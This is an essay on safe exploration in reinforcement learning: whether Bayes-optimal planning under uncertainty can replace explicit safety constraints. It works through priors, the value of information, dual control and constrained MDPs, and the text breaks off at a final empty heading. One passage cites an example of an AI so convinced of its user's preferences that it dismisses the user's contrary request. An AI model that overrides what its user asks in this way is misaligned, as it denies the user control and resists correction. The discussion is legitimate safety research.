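# Can acting optimally under uncertainty replace hand-written safety constraints?

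## Two ways to keep an agent out of danger

In control theory and reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and tries to score well on some measure of success. Examples include a warehouse robot and a program that manages a share portfolio. Agents can do damage, especially while they are still learning how their surroundings work, and designers have two broad ways to prevent it. One is to write rules that limit the agent's behaviour however much it could gain by breaking them. The other is to give the agent a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, including dangerous ones, and let it plan as well as it can under that distribution. The agent then avoids dangerous acts because it expects them to lower its score overall, so nobody has to forbid them one by one. Whether this kind of planning can replace hand-written rules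 depends on how good the distribution has to be and how hard it is to write down.

For some machines, a simple rule is enough. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks for safety research, describes a factory arm that learns to assemble widgets by trial and error. Early in training, the arm may flail at random and hit someone. Its operators can put a barrier around it or shut it down whenever a person comes too close. OpenAI noted that such physical measures will not always be possible for systems that work under a wider range of conditions, in which case designers need a more general way to describe both the task and the danger.

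### Decision problems and beliefs about them

The usual description of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game. The state contains the picture of the track and the car's speed, the actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and the reward is one at the finish and zero everywhere else.

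A policy maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities of actions. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. In the racing game, the discount makes speed worthwhile, because a reward of 1 that arrives after t steps adds only γᵗ to the return. Since chance affects every run, we compare policies by their expected return, which is the average over all the runs a policy could produce.

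If an agent knows the Markov decision process (MDP) it is in, it only has to compute the best policy, but usually it doesn't know the MDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop that suggests products without knowing how customers will respond. The shop has to learn this while it sells, so a suggestion that brings in less money now may still be worthwhile if the shop learns something that increases its later earnings.

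Model uncertainty is different from chance. The environment is everything that determines what follows from the agent's actions (in some problems this includes the reward), and model uncertainty is not knowing which environment the agent is in. The Chain, a standard test problem in the survey by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, shows the difference. The agent moves along a row of five states. One action moves it a step to the right with probability 0.8 and returns it to the start with probability 0.2; the other action has these odds reversed. Even an agent that knows these probabilities goes back to the start one time in five when it uses the better action, because of chance that learning cannot remove. An agent that does not know which action is better has model uncertainty, which it can reduce by trying both.

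Engineers make the same distinction. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write a robot's next state as a function of its present state, the command it receives and a random disturbance. They split this function into a part known beforehand and a part the robot must learn from data, such as how the weight of an unfamiliar load is distributed.

The prior is the agent's probability distribution over environments before it has seen any data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each environment by the probability of the observations in that environment, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose an agent in the Chain problem considers two environments equally likely. The first action advances it with probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. It tries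 the action and advances. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the posterior probability of the favourable environment is 80 percent. A second advance raises it to about 94 percent.

Someone has to supply the prior. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) defines it as the distribution of environments the agent could face, and treats it as given before the agent starts. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues likewise assume the designer can express what is known about the problem as probabilities, though the first difficulty they list is choosing the right representation for that knowledge.

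A Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return under the prior, taking into account what the agent will learn as it acts. To find it, the agent's belief is treated as part of the state. Every action then affects both the world and the belief, and planning takes both effects into account. An action that earns no reward may still be the best one if what it reveals improves later choices enough. The value of information is the expected improvement from being able to look or ask before acting.

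Exact planning of this sort takes an enormous amount of computation. According to the survey, the number of combinations of state and belief grows as the number of states raised to the power of the planning horizon, so five states and ten steps already give nearly ten million. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) notes that a Bayes-optimal policy can always be found, given sufficient computing power. But "optimal" here means best with respect to the agent's prior belief, as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) makes explicit, so an optimal policy can still be ruinous if the prior is bad.

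A constraint is a limit on behaviour that designers state separately from the reward and that no amount of reward can override. Brunke and colleagues describe a control problem as having a model of the system, a cost function for the task, and constraints for safety, such as a requirement that a self-driving car stay in its lane. They distinguish three levels of strictness. A hard constraint must hold at every step, and a probabilistic one must hold with at least a stated probability. The weakest level only encourages compliance, by penalising violations or capping their expected total over a run. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, so only some of what engineers call constraints meet the definition given here.

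### A delivery robot and a shortcut

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel and can take either a long road or a shortcut. The long road is safe and gives a return of 0. The shortcut gives a return of 1 if it is clear, but it may hide a trap, which is a state that destroys value and that the agent cannot leave, such as a shaft under rotten boards. If the robot drives into the trap, the return is −1000. The robot assigns probability p to the trap being there. Before choosing a road, it can inspect the shortcut, which reduces its return by 0.2 and always reveals whether there is a trap.

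| Plan | Shortcut is clear | Shortcut hides the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long road | 0 | 0 |
| Take the shortcut without looking | 1 | −1000 |
| Inspect, then take the shortcut only if it is clear | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The probability p expresses model uncertainty. The shaft is either there or not, and the robot does not know which. If instead loose rocks fell at random on a fraction p of trips, driving in without an inspection would have the same expected return, but inspecting first would be a waste because it could not predict a rockfall.

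A designer who uses rules might tell this robot never to enter a shortcut it has not inspected. The rule needs no estimate of p or the loss, but someone must have foreseen that shortcuts could be dangerous. A designer who relies on planning gives the robot p and the payoffs and lets it choose.

That designer can go wrong in two ways. The first is to include the true environment in the prior but give it the wrong probability. Suppose one such shortcut in a hundred hides a shaft, but the designer has set p at one in a million. Evidence can still correct this error. An observation that is ten thousand times more likely when there is a shaft would raise the robot's estimate from one in a million to about one percent.

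Now suppose that the real danger is a bridge that holds an empty robot but collapses under a loaded one, and that no environment in the robot's prior contains such a bridge. The true environment is then a missing hypothesis, with probability zero. Bayes' rule only multiplies and rescales probabilities, so this one stays at zero whatever the robot observes. The robot will attribute every odd reading to one of the environments in its prior. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on machines that learn what people want, gives a similar example in which an AI is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream, and the user asks for chocolate. The AI remains convinced, and may explain the request as the user's reluctance to admit to plain tastes.

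### The exchange between Hubinger and Shah

In December 2019, two researchers debated the choice between rules and probabilities on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. They were discussing exploration, which is action an agent takes to find something out. Evan Hubinger had written about how to make exploration safe. He observed that much of the existing research aimed to keep agents out of traps, and gave Safety Gym as an example. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, proposed constraints as the standard way to state the problem. Hubinger saw such work as limiting exploration, and he asked whether constraints or uncertainty was the right way to limit it. He had in mind agents that are unsure which goal their designers want them to pursue, so the uncertainty in his question includes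 uncertainty about the reward.

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, argued that an agent with the right uncertainty does the right thing by acting optimally under it. He thought exploration needs to be limited only if one fears that the agent cannot work out the value of information properly. He added that designers could avoid the need for exploration by supplying the information another way, such as through human advice, which spares the agent the losses it would otherwise incur while learning. He said people use constraints because it is difficult to build them into the reward, since somebody must then tune a number that sets how much task performance a violation is worth.

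Hubinger conceded the point in principle but replied that getting the right uncertainty could be quite difficult, so his question remained open in practice. He also doubted that anyone knew what the right distribution over goals would be, how an agent should learn it, or how to verify that a given agent valued information in the intended way.

Part of the discussion was about who does the exploring. Within an episode, meaning a single run of the task, the agent can follow its own policy to explore and find out which environment it is in. Across episodes, a training algorithm written by people tries out behaviours to find which ones are rewarded, and the agent does not weigh the downsides of doing so. Shah's answer applies to an agent that plans over its own future learning, but not to a training procedure that crashes a car a thousand times to produce a careful driver.

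The boundary may not last. Aray, who had worked on Safety Gym, predicted in the comments on a follow-up post by Hubinger that episodes would eventually become obsolete, since people learn without them. Another commenter proposed treating the whole series of episodes as one decision problem and measuring regret, the shortfall against the best possible policy. If a catastrophe would outweigh every other loss, an algorithm that keeps regret low has to be safe while it learns. This extends Shah's claim from the agent to the training process, but someone still has to describe the possible catastrophes.

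### The argument in four premises

The case for dropping hand-written constraints, which neither man set out in full, needs four premises:

1. Optimal planning under a correct distribution over environments already includes the caution that good rules would enforce.
2. Whatever a constraint demands, rewards and beliefs can express.
3. Moderate errors in the distribution do limited harm.
4. A good enough distribution is easier to specify than good enough rules.

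If all four are true, designers can leave out the rules and spend their effort on the distribution.

Premise 1 restates Shah's answer, and it depends on what "correct" means. A distribution can be correct in the sense that it matches the actual frequency of traps, and the agent may still drive into one, because unlikely events sometimes happen. The premise therefore supports only caution in proportion to the odds and the stakes. Brunke and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions built into the formal problem, and this applies to the stronger protection that a hard constraint seems to offer. For example, a rule against entering shafts protects a robot only if it can tell where the shafts are.

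Hubinger and Shah nearly agreed on premise 2. Hubinger wrote in the follow-up that he would generally count constraints as part of the objective, only specified somewhat differently, and Shah said that merging them with the reward was difficult, but not that it was impossible. Shah's remark also makes premise 4 harder to defend. If people write constraints because the equivalent reward is harder to get right, then the constraint is easier to specify, at least in those cases.

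Neither of them addressed how accurate the agent's probabilities have to be, which is the subject of premise 3. With a loss of 1000 at stake, changing the probability of a trap from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred raises the expected loss from 0.1 to 10, and a designer guessing at rare events could easily be off by that much. The accuracy needed also determines how much premise 4 requires. If small errors do little harm, a rough distribution will do, and writing one may well be less work than foreseeing every dangerous act. If they do a lot of harm, the designer needs accurate probabilities for events that almost nobody has observed.

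## How optimal planning under uncertainty produces caution

The delivery robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand, so we can use it to test premise 1. We check whether the robot, if it plans optimally with the correct p, is as careful as good rules would make it.

With the payoffs given earlier, the expected return is 1 − 1001p for driving straight in, 0.8 − p for inspecting first, and 0 for taking the long road. The robot therefore drives straight in when p is below 0.0002, inspects first when p is between 0.0002 and 0.8, and takes the long road when p is above 0.8. It inspects over most of the range even though nobody has written a rule about inspection.

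The value of information explains both thresholds. Without an inspection, the robot does best to drive in when p is below 1/1001 and to take the long road otherwise. With a free inspection it could expect 1 − p, because it would use the shortcut only when it was clear. The gain from inspecting is therefore 1000p when p is below 1/1001, and 1 − p above that. The gain is 0.1 at p = 0.0001, nearly 1 at p = 0.001, and 0.1 again at p = 0.9. Inspecting subtracts 0.2, so it is not worthwhile when a shaft is very unlikely or when the shortcut is almost certainly unusable.

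A robot with a rule never to enter an uninspected shortcut would behave the same as the planner when p, the probability of a shaft, is above 0.0002. Below that, the planner takes a risk that the rule forbids. At p = 0.0001, its average payoff is 0.1 higher per trip than the rule-following robot's, but it falls into a shaft about once in ten thousand trips to different shortcuts. A designer who finds this too risky must think that losing a robot is worse than the assigned payoff of −1000, so the mistake is in that payoff rather than in the planning.

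The planner can also be more careful than the rule. Suppose that each inspection independently misses a shaft one time in a hundred, and that p is 0.5. The rule allows the robot to drive in after one clear reading, and a robot that does so has an expected return of −4.7. The planner instead updates its belief after each reading. After one clear reading, the probability of a shaft is still about 1 percent, and driving in at that point is worth −8.9. After a second, the probability is about one in ten thousand, and driving in is worth 0.9. The best plan is to look twice and enter only if both readings are clear, which has an expected return of 0.15, including the cost of looking. A designer could write a rule that requires two inspections, but would need the sensor's error rate and p to know that two is the right number.

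### A state that includes the belief

The same reasoning extends to problems with many steps. The usual model is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace to Duff's 2002 dissertation, *Optimal learning*. Each state in this model pairs a physical state s with a belief b. The belief can be stored as counts of how often each next state has followed each action, with imaginary starting counts that express the prior. The agent estimates the probability of a next state by dividing that state's count by the total.

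The Bellman equation, the standard equation for planning in an MDP, then gives the value of the best policy from any such pair:

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which this version assumes the agent knows, and γ is the discount factor. P(s′ | s, b, a) is the probability of reaching s′, averaged over all the environments the agent considers possible, and b′ is the agent's belief after it observes that it has reached s′. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) applies this model to AI assistants whose users have a limited capacity to weigh options.

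Information has value in this equation because of the updated belief b′. If the old belief b replaced it, the agent would plan as though it would never learn anything. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* gives the example of someone who must divide twenty flips between two coins of unknown bias and wants as many heads as possible. A two-flip version can be worked out on paper. One coin lands heads 55 percent of the time, and the other is equally likely to have any bias. The imaginary counts for the unknown coin are one head and one tail, so its predicted chance of heads is 50 percent.

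An agent that ignored learning would flip the familiar coin twice and expect 1.10 heads. If it flips the unknown coin first, it expects only 0.5 heads from that flip. But a head would change the counts to two and one, raising the predicted chance of another head to 67 percent, and after a tail the agent could switch to the familiar coin. The second flip then yields about 0.608 heads on average, for a total of 1.108. The unknown coin is the better first choice because it lowers the expected number of heads by 0.05 on the first flip and raises it by 0.058 on the second.

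The equation also shows why an agent that values information does not drive into a shaft to find out whether it is there. Once the robot is in the shaft, it can't use what it has learned, so its loss is the same whatever it knows. An inspection produces the same belief but leaves the robot at the fork, where it can still choose which way to go.

Some designers reward agents for gathering information as a goal in itself, even when the agent has no use for it. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that this increases regret when the reward function is fixed. It can help when an adversary chooses new goals after seeing the agent's data. A rival method tailors its uncertainty estimates to the goal at hand. These estimates are accurate for any goal fixed in advance, but not for one chosen after the data is seen, so the method incurs regret in that case.

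### Caution and probing

Control engineers worked on this problem long before the term "Bayesian reinforcement learning" existed. Duff and Barto credit Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba with planning over pairs of state and information in 1959. Soon afterwards, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called the idea dual control, because every action both moves the system and affects what the controller can learn about it. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) treats dual control and Bayesian reinforcement learning as one field.

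Feldbaum distinguished caution (acting less forcefully because the effects are uncertain) from probing (acting in order to learn). Bar-Shalom (1981), in *Stochastic dynamic programming*, connected both to dynamic programming, which solves a Bellman equation by working backwards from the last step. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), written as a term paper in 2002, confirms on two small problems that the solution determines the balance between sensing and acting without a separate rule for it.

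Klenske and Hennig demonstrate caution on a system described by a single number x, which the controller wants to bring to zero. The next value of x is ax + bu plus some noise, where u is the controller's input. The controller knows a but has only a belief about b, with mean μ and variance σ². Effort costs Uu². If the controller treats μ as the truth, its best input is

u = −aμx / (μ² + U).

If it minimises the expected cost over its whole belief, it has to reckon with the average square of ax + bu, which is (ax + μu)² + σ²u². Uncertainty about b therefore acts like a surcharge on large inputs, and the best input becomes

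u = −aμx / (μ² + σ² + U).

When a, μ and x all equal 1 and effort carries no penalty, a controller that treats its estimate as exact applies −1. One that accounts for its uncertainty applies −0.5 when the variance is 1 and −0.1 when it is 9. The designer asked only for a low average squared error and added no penalty for bold actions.

This controller plans only one step ahead, and it can fail to learn b. The smaller its input, the less the result reveals about b. If the variance is very large, the controller does almost nothing and learns almost nothing, so the variance stays large. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon. Probing appears only in plans of at least two steps, because a better estimate of b is useless after the last step.

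Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured both effects in a two-step problem of the same kind. For each of seven sets of parameters, they found the best first input by simulating each candidate 10,000 times, then compared it with the input chosen by a controller that treats its best guess as correct. The best input was smaller in five of the seven cases. In one of these, it was 2.46 with an average loss of 12.5, compared with 5.30 and an average loss of 17.2 for the best-guess controller.

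In another case the mean estimate of b was zero, so the controller could not tell whether a push would move the system up or down. The best-guess controller and three more elaborate methods all did nothing, each with a cost of 24.1. The best input was 1.67, with a cost of 17.6. Optimal planning thus makes an agent cautious when the uncertain effects of its actions would add a lot to the cost, but bolder when staying ignorant would. It will not produce an agent that always does less when it is unsure, so a designer who wants that behavior needs a rule.

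Probing is safe only if the agent has a harmless way to do it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the problem of learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them, and deals with it by assuming that the agent always has a safe action to fall back on. The delivery robot has the long road and the inspection because the example includes them. Without the inspection, it would take the long road whenever p was above 1/1001, and it would never find out which of the shortcuts it avoided were clear.

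### Planners that have the right belief and still drive in

An agent can hold correct probabilities and use them badly. Suppose that p is 0.01, and compare four robots that all know this.

| How the robot uses its belief | What it does | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for the single likeliest environment | Drives in | −9.01 |
| Samples from the posterior | Drives in 99 times in 100, otherwise takes the long road | −8.92 |
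| Plans for the average environment | Takes the long road | 0 |
| Plans Bayes-optimally | Inspects | 0.79 |

A robot that plans only for the most likely environment has no reason to stop, because that environment contains no shaft. Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, draws one environment at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one, so 99 times in 100 it acts as if there were no shaft. A robot that plans for the average environment accounts for the danger, but treats the shortcut as if it gave way at random on one trip in a hundred. It treats uncertainty about whether the shaft exists as random chance, which an inspection cannot predict.

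None of these three ever inspects, because inspection is not the best action in any single environment. A robot that knew the shortcut was clear would drive in, and one that knew about the shaft would take the long road. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) proves more generally that the Bayes-optimal policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent considers possible. It also proves that a policy can be optimal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and still do worse on average than acting at random, if its losses in the remaining cases are large enough.

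Posterior sampling earned its good reputation on problems without traps. In their survey, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a proof by Sudipto Guha and Kamesh Munagala that, for a gambler with two slot machines, posterior sampling on average chooses the worse machine at most twice as often as the best possible policy does. A wrong choice there does little harm, and its result corrects the gambler's belief before the next choice, whereas the robot in the shaft cannot choose again. Klenske and Hennig make the related objection that posterior sampling ignores how actions change future beliefs. They consider this most serious in a single continuing run, where the controller cannot expect to return to a state it knows.

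Shah made an exception for agents that cannot calculate the value of information properly. This exception includes any agent that uses posterior sampling, even though such an agent has a prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and acts on the result.

### Approximating the optimal plan

The Bayes-optimal plan is hard to compute because the number of state-belief pairs grows too fast with the planning horizon. Duff and Barto report that Bellman called this the problem of the expanding grid. Even when the state is a single number, as in Klenske and Hennig's system, the expected cost of a two-step plan has no closed-form expression, because the best second input depends on the unknown parameter b in a complicated way. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) still addresses just one problem of this type.

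A gambler choosing among slot machines can compute a number called the Gittins index for each machine from that machine's own record, and always playing the machine with the highest index is optimal. This works because a machine does not change while the gambler plays another. Most environments lack this property, so designers must approximate the optimal strategy.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* approximates Bayes-optimal planning by simulation. Its algorithm repeatedly draws an environment from the agent's belief, simulates one run in it, and records the result in a tree of possible histories. Posterior sampling acts on a single draw from the belief, whereas this algorithm combines many before choosing an action. As the number of samples goes to infinity, the algorithm converges to the Bayes-optimal policy.

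Meta-training does most of the computation before the agent is used. Designers generate many environments and train a neural network on them, picking one at random for each run without telling the network which it is. The network has a memory that lasts for the whole run, so it can act on what it has seen so far. The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise its average return over all runs.

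That average estimates the expected return over the distribution from which the designers draw the environments. A network that reaches the highest possible average is therefore Bayes-optimal for that distribution, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule or the Bellman equation into it. The distribution serves as the prior, so the designers in effect choose the prior when they build the simulator.

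Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks learn to behave Bayes-optimally. They used ten prediction tasks and four problems with two slot machines, all simple enough to compute the exact Bayes-optimal answer. Each run lasted 20 steps, with new hidden parameters drawn at the start. They trained ten networks per task and compared them with the optimal agent over 500 runs. The trained networks' behavior was "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agent's, and in two examples it remained so when the run was extended to 30 steps.

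Mikulik and colleagues also looked for a mapping from the internal states of one agent to those of the other that would preserve its outputs. The Bayes-optimal agent could stand in for the network quite accurately, but the network could not always stand in for the Bayes-optimal agent. They suspect that the networks store more information than they need, such as the order in which heads and tails came up when only the totals matter.

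These results support the theory on easy tasks. Mikulik and colleagues point out that in harder tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may fail to find it. Their tasks also contained no traps. A network can learn to judge slot machines from a few thousand ordinary runs, but it learns about shafts only from runs that contain one. If one shortcut in a hundred hides a shaft and designers train the network on 200 shortcuts, there is a 13 percent chance that none of them hides a shaft, in which case the network would learn to drive straight into shortcuts.

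### Training on a limited set of environments

Ghosh and colleagues studied what agents learn from a limited set of training environments. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5 percent of the time, peeking is the better choice. Like the delivery robot's inspection, peeking looks wasteful in every environment the agent knows well.

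The map gives the otters' location in full, but the robot is unsure how to read it, so part of the state is effectively hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. At the start of each run, an environment is drawn from the posterior given the training data, and the agent must act without knowing which one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return in the real test, provided that the true environment is drawn from the prior.

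The effect appeared in an experiment with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item shown, lost a point for every wrong guess, and could keep guessing for up to 20 steps. After training on 10,000 pictures, an agent using a standard algorithm called DQN repeated the same wrong answer when it misjudged a new picture. It had learned a fixed answer for each picture, but not what to do if that answer was wrong. An agent that ruled out failed guesses and tried the next most likely label did equally well in training and better on new pictures. Ruling out failed guesses is also the Bayes-optimal strategy.

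For larger problems, Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP, which trains four policies, each on a different random resample of the training levels, and penalises them for disagreeing. They tested it on four video games from the Procgen benchmark, with 200 training levels per game and five repetitions. On levels outside the training set, LEEP scored higher than the standard algorithm PPO in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, PPO ended up worse than the random policy it started from, and LEEP avoided this decline.

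The experiments support the claim that agents do better in unfamiliar places when their training accounts for uncertainty. They provide weaker evidence about safety, because the games measure points rather than damage and four policies only crudely approximate a posterior. Resampling also cannot add a danger that is absent from all the training levels, so the four policies will not encounter a shaft in training if none of the 200 shortcuts has one.

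### Averages and budgets

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents are neutral towards risk, because they consider only the expected return, and towards ambiguity, because they treat a guess like a well-established probability. Suppose one robot gets p = 0.0001 from a survey of a million shortcuts, and another gets the same figure from its designer's guess. For a single delivery, both robots drive in without looking. The paper alters meta-training to make agents sensitive to both risk and ambiguity, but these agents no longer simply maximise expected return.

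Researchers who plan with Bayesian beliefs often add safety limits. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, describes one family of methods that keeps expected costs below thresholds set by people. Another uses the conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Lee, Jang and colleagues, in *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, give the example of a Mars rover that should reach its target quickly but avoid ditches it could not leave. They use a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its return while keeping expected costs within set budgets, and look for the Bayes-optimal policy among those that stay within them.

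Their version of the Chain problem adds a cost of 1 each time the agent takes the action that leads towards the large reward at the end of the row, and the budget limits how often the agent can expect to take it. This cost is not part of the reward, so an agent that only maximised return would ignore it, however accurate its beliefs, and take the action whenever that increased its expected return. This doesn't contradict Premise 1, which is about what an agent does with a correct description of its environment, including the reward. But the planner can only be careful about losses that someone has included in that description.

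## Whether a constraint can be rewritten as a reward or a prior

In the Chain problem, Lee and colleagues set a budget for a cost that was not part of the agent's reward. Premise 2 implies that they could have replaced the budget with an equivalent change to the agent's reward or prior.

### A budget and a price

If J_r(π) is the expected return of a policy π, J_c(π) its expected total cost according to a separate cost function, and d the budget, the problem in a constrained MDP is to

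maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

The experiments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* use this formulation, as does recent work such as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026). A common way to solve the problem is to put a price λ on each unit of cost. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it turns the problem into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

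L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

With λ fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP whose reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost. If every budget had a fixed λ that always led to the same behaviour, designers could replace every budget with a penalty.

A small example shows that a fixed penalty can fail to replace a constraint. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B gives 0 and 0, and the average cost per choice may not exceed 0.3. An agent that plays A with probability q has an expected reward of q and an expected cost of q, so it does best within the limit by playing A 30 percent of the time. With a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost, its expected score is q(1 − λ), so it always plays A if λ is below 1 and always plays B if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, every q gives the same score, and the agent has no reason to choose 30 percent.

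*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards ensures that the agent learns to do so.

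Their remedy is to let the penalty change while the agent acts, and to include its current value in the state the agent uses to choose actions. The penalty rises when the agent has gone over its limit and falls when it has stayed under. In the problem with A and B, each A raises the penalty by 0.7 of a step and each B lowers it by 0.3 of a step, so the penalty stays near 1 only if the agent plays A three times in ten. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this method meets every requirement in the long run and earns close to the best possible return. It can take a while to meet the requirements, though. If the penalty starts at zero and the step is 0.1, the agent plays A fifteen times before it first plays B.

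A fixed penalty does work in some problems. If playing A became less rewarding the more the agent did it, so that playing it a share q of the time gave a reward of 2q − q², a penalty of 1.4 per unit of q would lead the agent to play A exactly 30 percent of the time. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on training neural networks, shows that the right fixed penalty always exists in well-behaved convex problems. Deep learning problems are rarely convex. Even when a suitable penalty exists, a designer who knows only the limit has to search for it. In one of the paper's examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a penalty that achieved this without removing too many took seven full training runs.

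### What it means to express a constraint

Whether rewards can express constraints depends on what "express" means. On the weaker meaning, a reward expresses a task if the behaviour the designer wants is optimal under it. Such a reward is easy to construct for any policy that picks a single action in each state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) assigns a reward of +1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 when it takes any other.

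Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prefer a stricter definition of rewriting a constraint as a reward, in which the reward must rank all policies as the designer would. Training seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. They prove that no single reward based on the current state and action can reproduce the ranking given by "maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold", except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

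A budget is hard to rewrite as a reward because it makes preferences change abruptly at its limit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences among gambles amount to maximising an expected value only if they satisfy four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that constrained MDPs can violate two of them, independence and continuity.

Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option. Under a budget of 0.3, which allows A at most 30 percent of the time, a designer prefers "always B" to "always A". If each option is mixed with an 80 percent chance of B, the choice is between never playing A and playing it 20 percent of the time. The designer now prefers playing A 20 percent of the time, because that is within budget and earns more, so the preference reverses and independence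 fails. Continuity also fails, because playing A 30 percent of the time is the best policy available, but playing it slightly more often is unacceptable.

A defender of premise 2 can use this result against the budget. If designers cannot explain why 31 percent is intolerable when 30 percent is ideal, their budget probably stands in for a loss they have not measured, and they would do better to measure it and put it in the reward. This reply is convincing when the costs are repair bills or wasted fuel, but less so when the limit comes from outside, as with a legal cap on emissions, because the designer must then meet a particular number.

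### The case for constraints in Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) argues for keeping safety requirements out of the reward, partly because no one can work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety and check it before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

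A fixed penalty for falling into a shaft does not hold the delivery robot to a fixed level of risk. If a fall gives a return of −L and an inspection reduces the return by 0.2, the robot drives in without looking when the probability of a shaft is below 0.2/L. A designer who wants it to accept no uninspected risk above 0.001 can set L at 200. But if an inspection later reduces the return by 0.4, the same robot will accept a risk of up to 0.002, because L sets only the value placed on the robot.

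A fixed limit on risk creates the same difficulty in the other direction. A robot with a limit of 0.001 will inspect to avoid a risk of 0.002 even if a fall would mean a loss of only 10. The reward lost to the inspection is then ten times the expected loss it prevents. A designer who sets a penalty has to accept whatever level of risk results, and one who sets a limit has to accept whatever reward is lost by staying within it. Which is easier to set therefore depends on whether the designer knows the size of the loss or the acceptable risk.

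Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits are better than penalties for accountability. Outsiders can check whether a stated limit is met, and raising it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data.

Ray and colleagues' second reason is that a fixed penalty may produce a safe policy by the end of training but does not require the agent to be safe while it learns. This argument applies to training by trial and error, but not to an ideal Bayes-optimal planner, which already counts losses during learning.

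Stating a constraint does not guarantee safety during training either. On 18 simulated tasks, the Safety Gym researchers compared the standard algorithm PPO with a version that adjusted a penalty on costs as it learned. By the end of training, the adjusted version exceeded its cost limit by less than 3 percent as much as ordinary PPO did. Averaged over all of training, though, it still incurred costs at about a quarter of ordinary PPO's rate, and its final return was about a quarter as high. The experiment does not test premise 2, because ordinary PPO's reward contained no information about the costs.

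The paper also records the objection that its proposed constraints only move the specification problem, because someone has to write the cost functions and may write them badly. The researchers replied that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they can learn rewards. They also conjectured that separating "dos" from "don'ts" makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a cost for striking a person still applies when a robot switches from assembling widgets to assembling something else, though the reward for assembling widgets is then of little use.

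Under this reply, constraints still need specifying, and its claim about reuse is plausible but untested in the paper. The reply is also compatible with using a planner, since a designer can reuse a cost function as one term of a reward. That term then needs a weight, and a weight that suits one job may be too low for another with larger rewards.

### Rules written as beliefs

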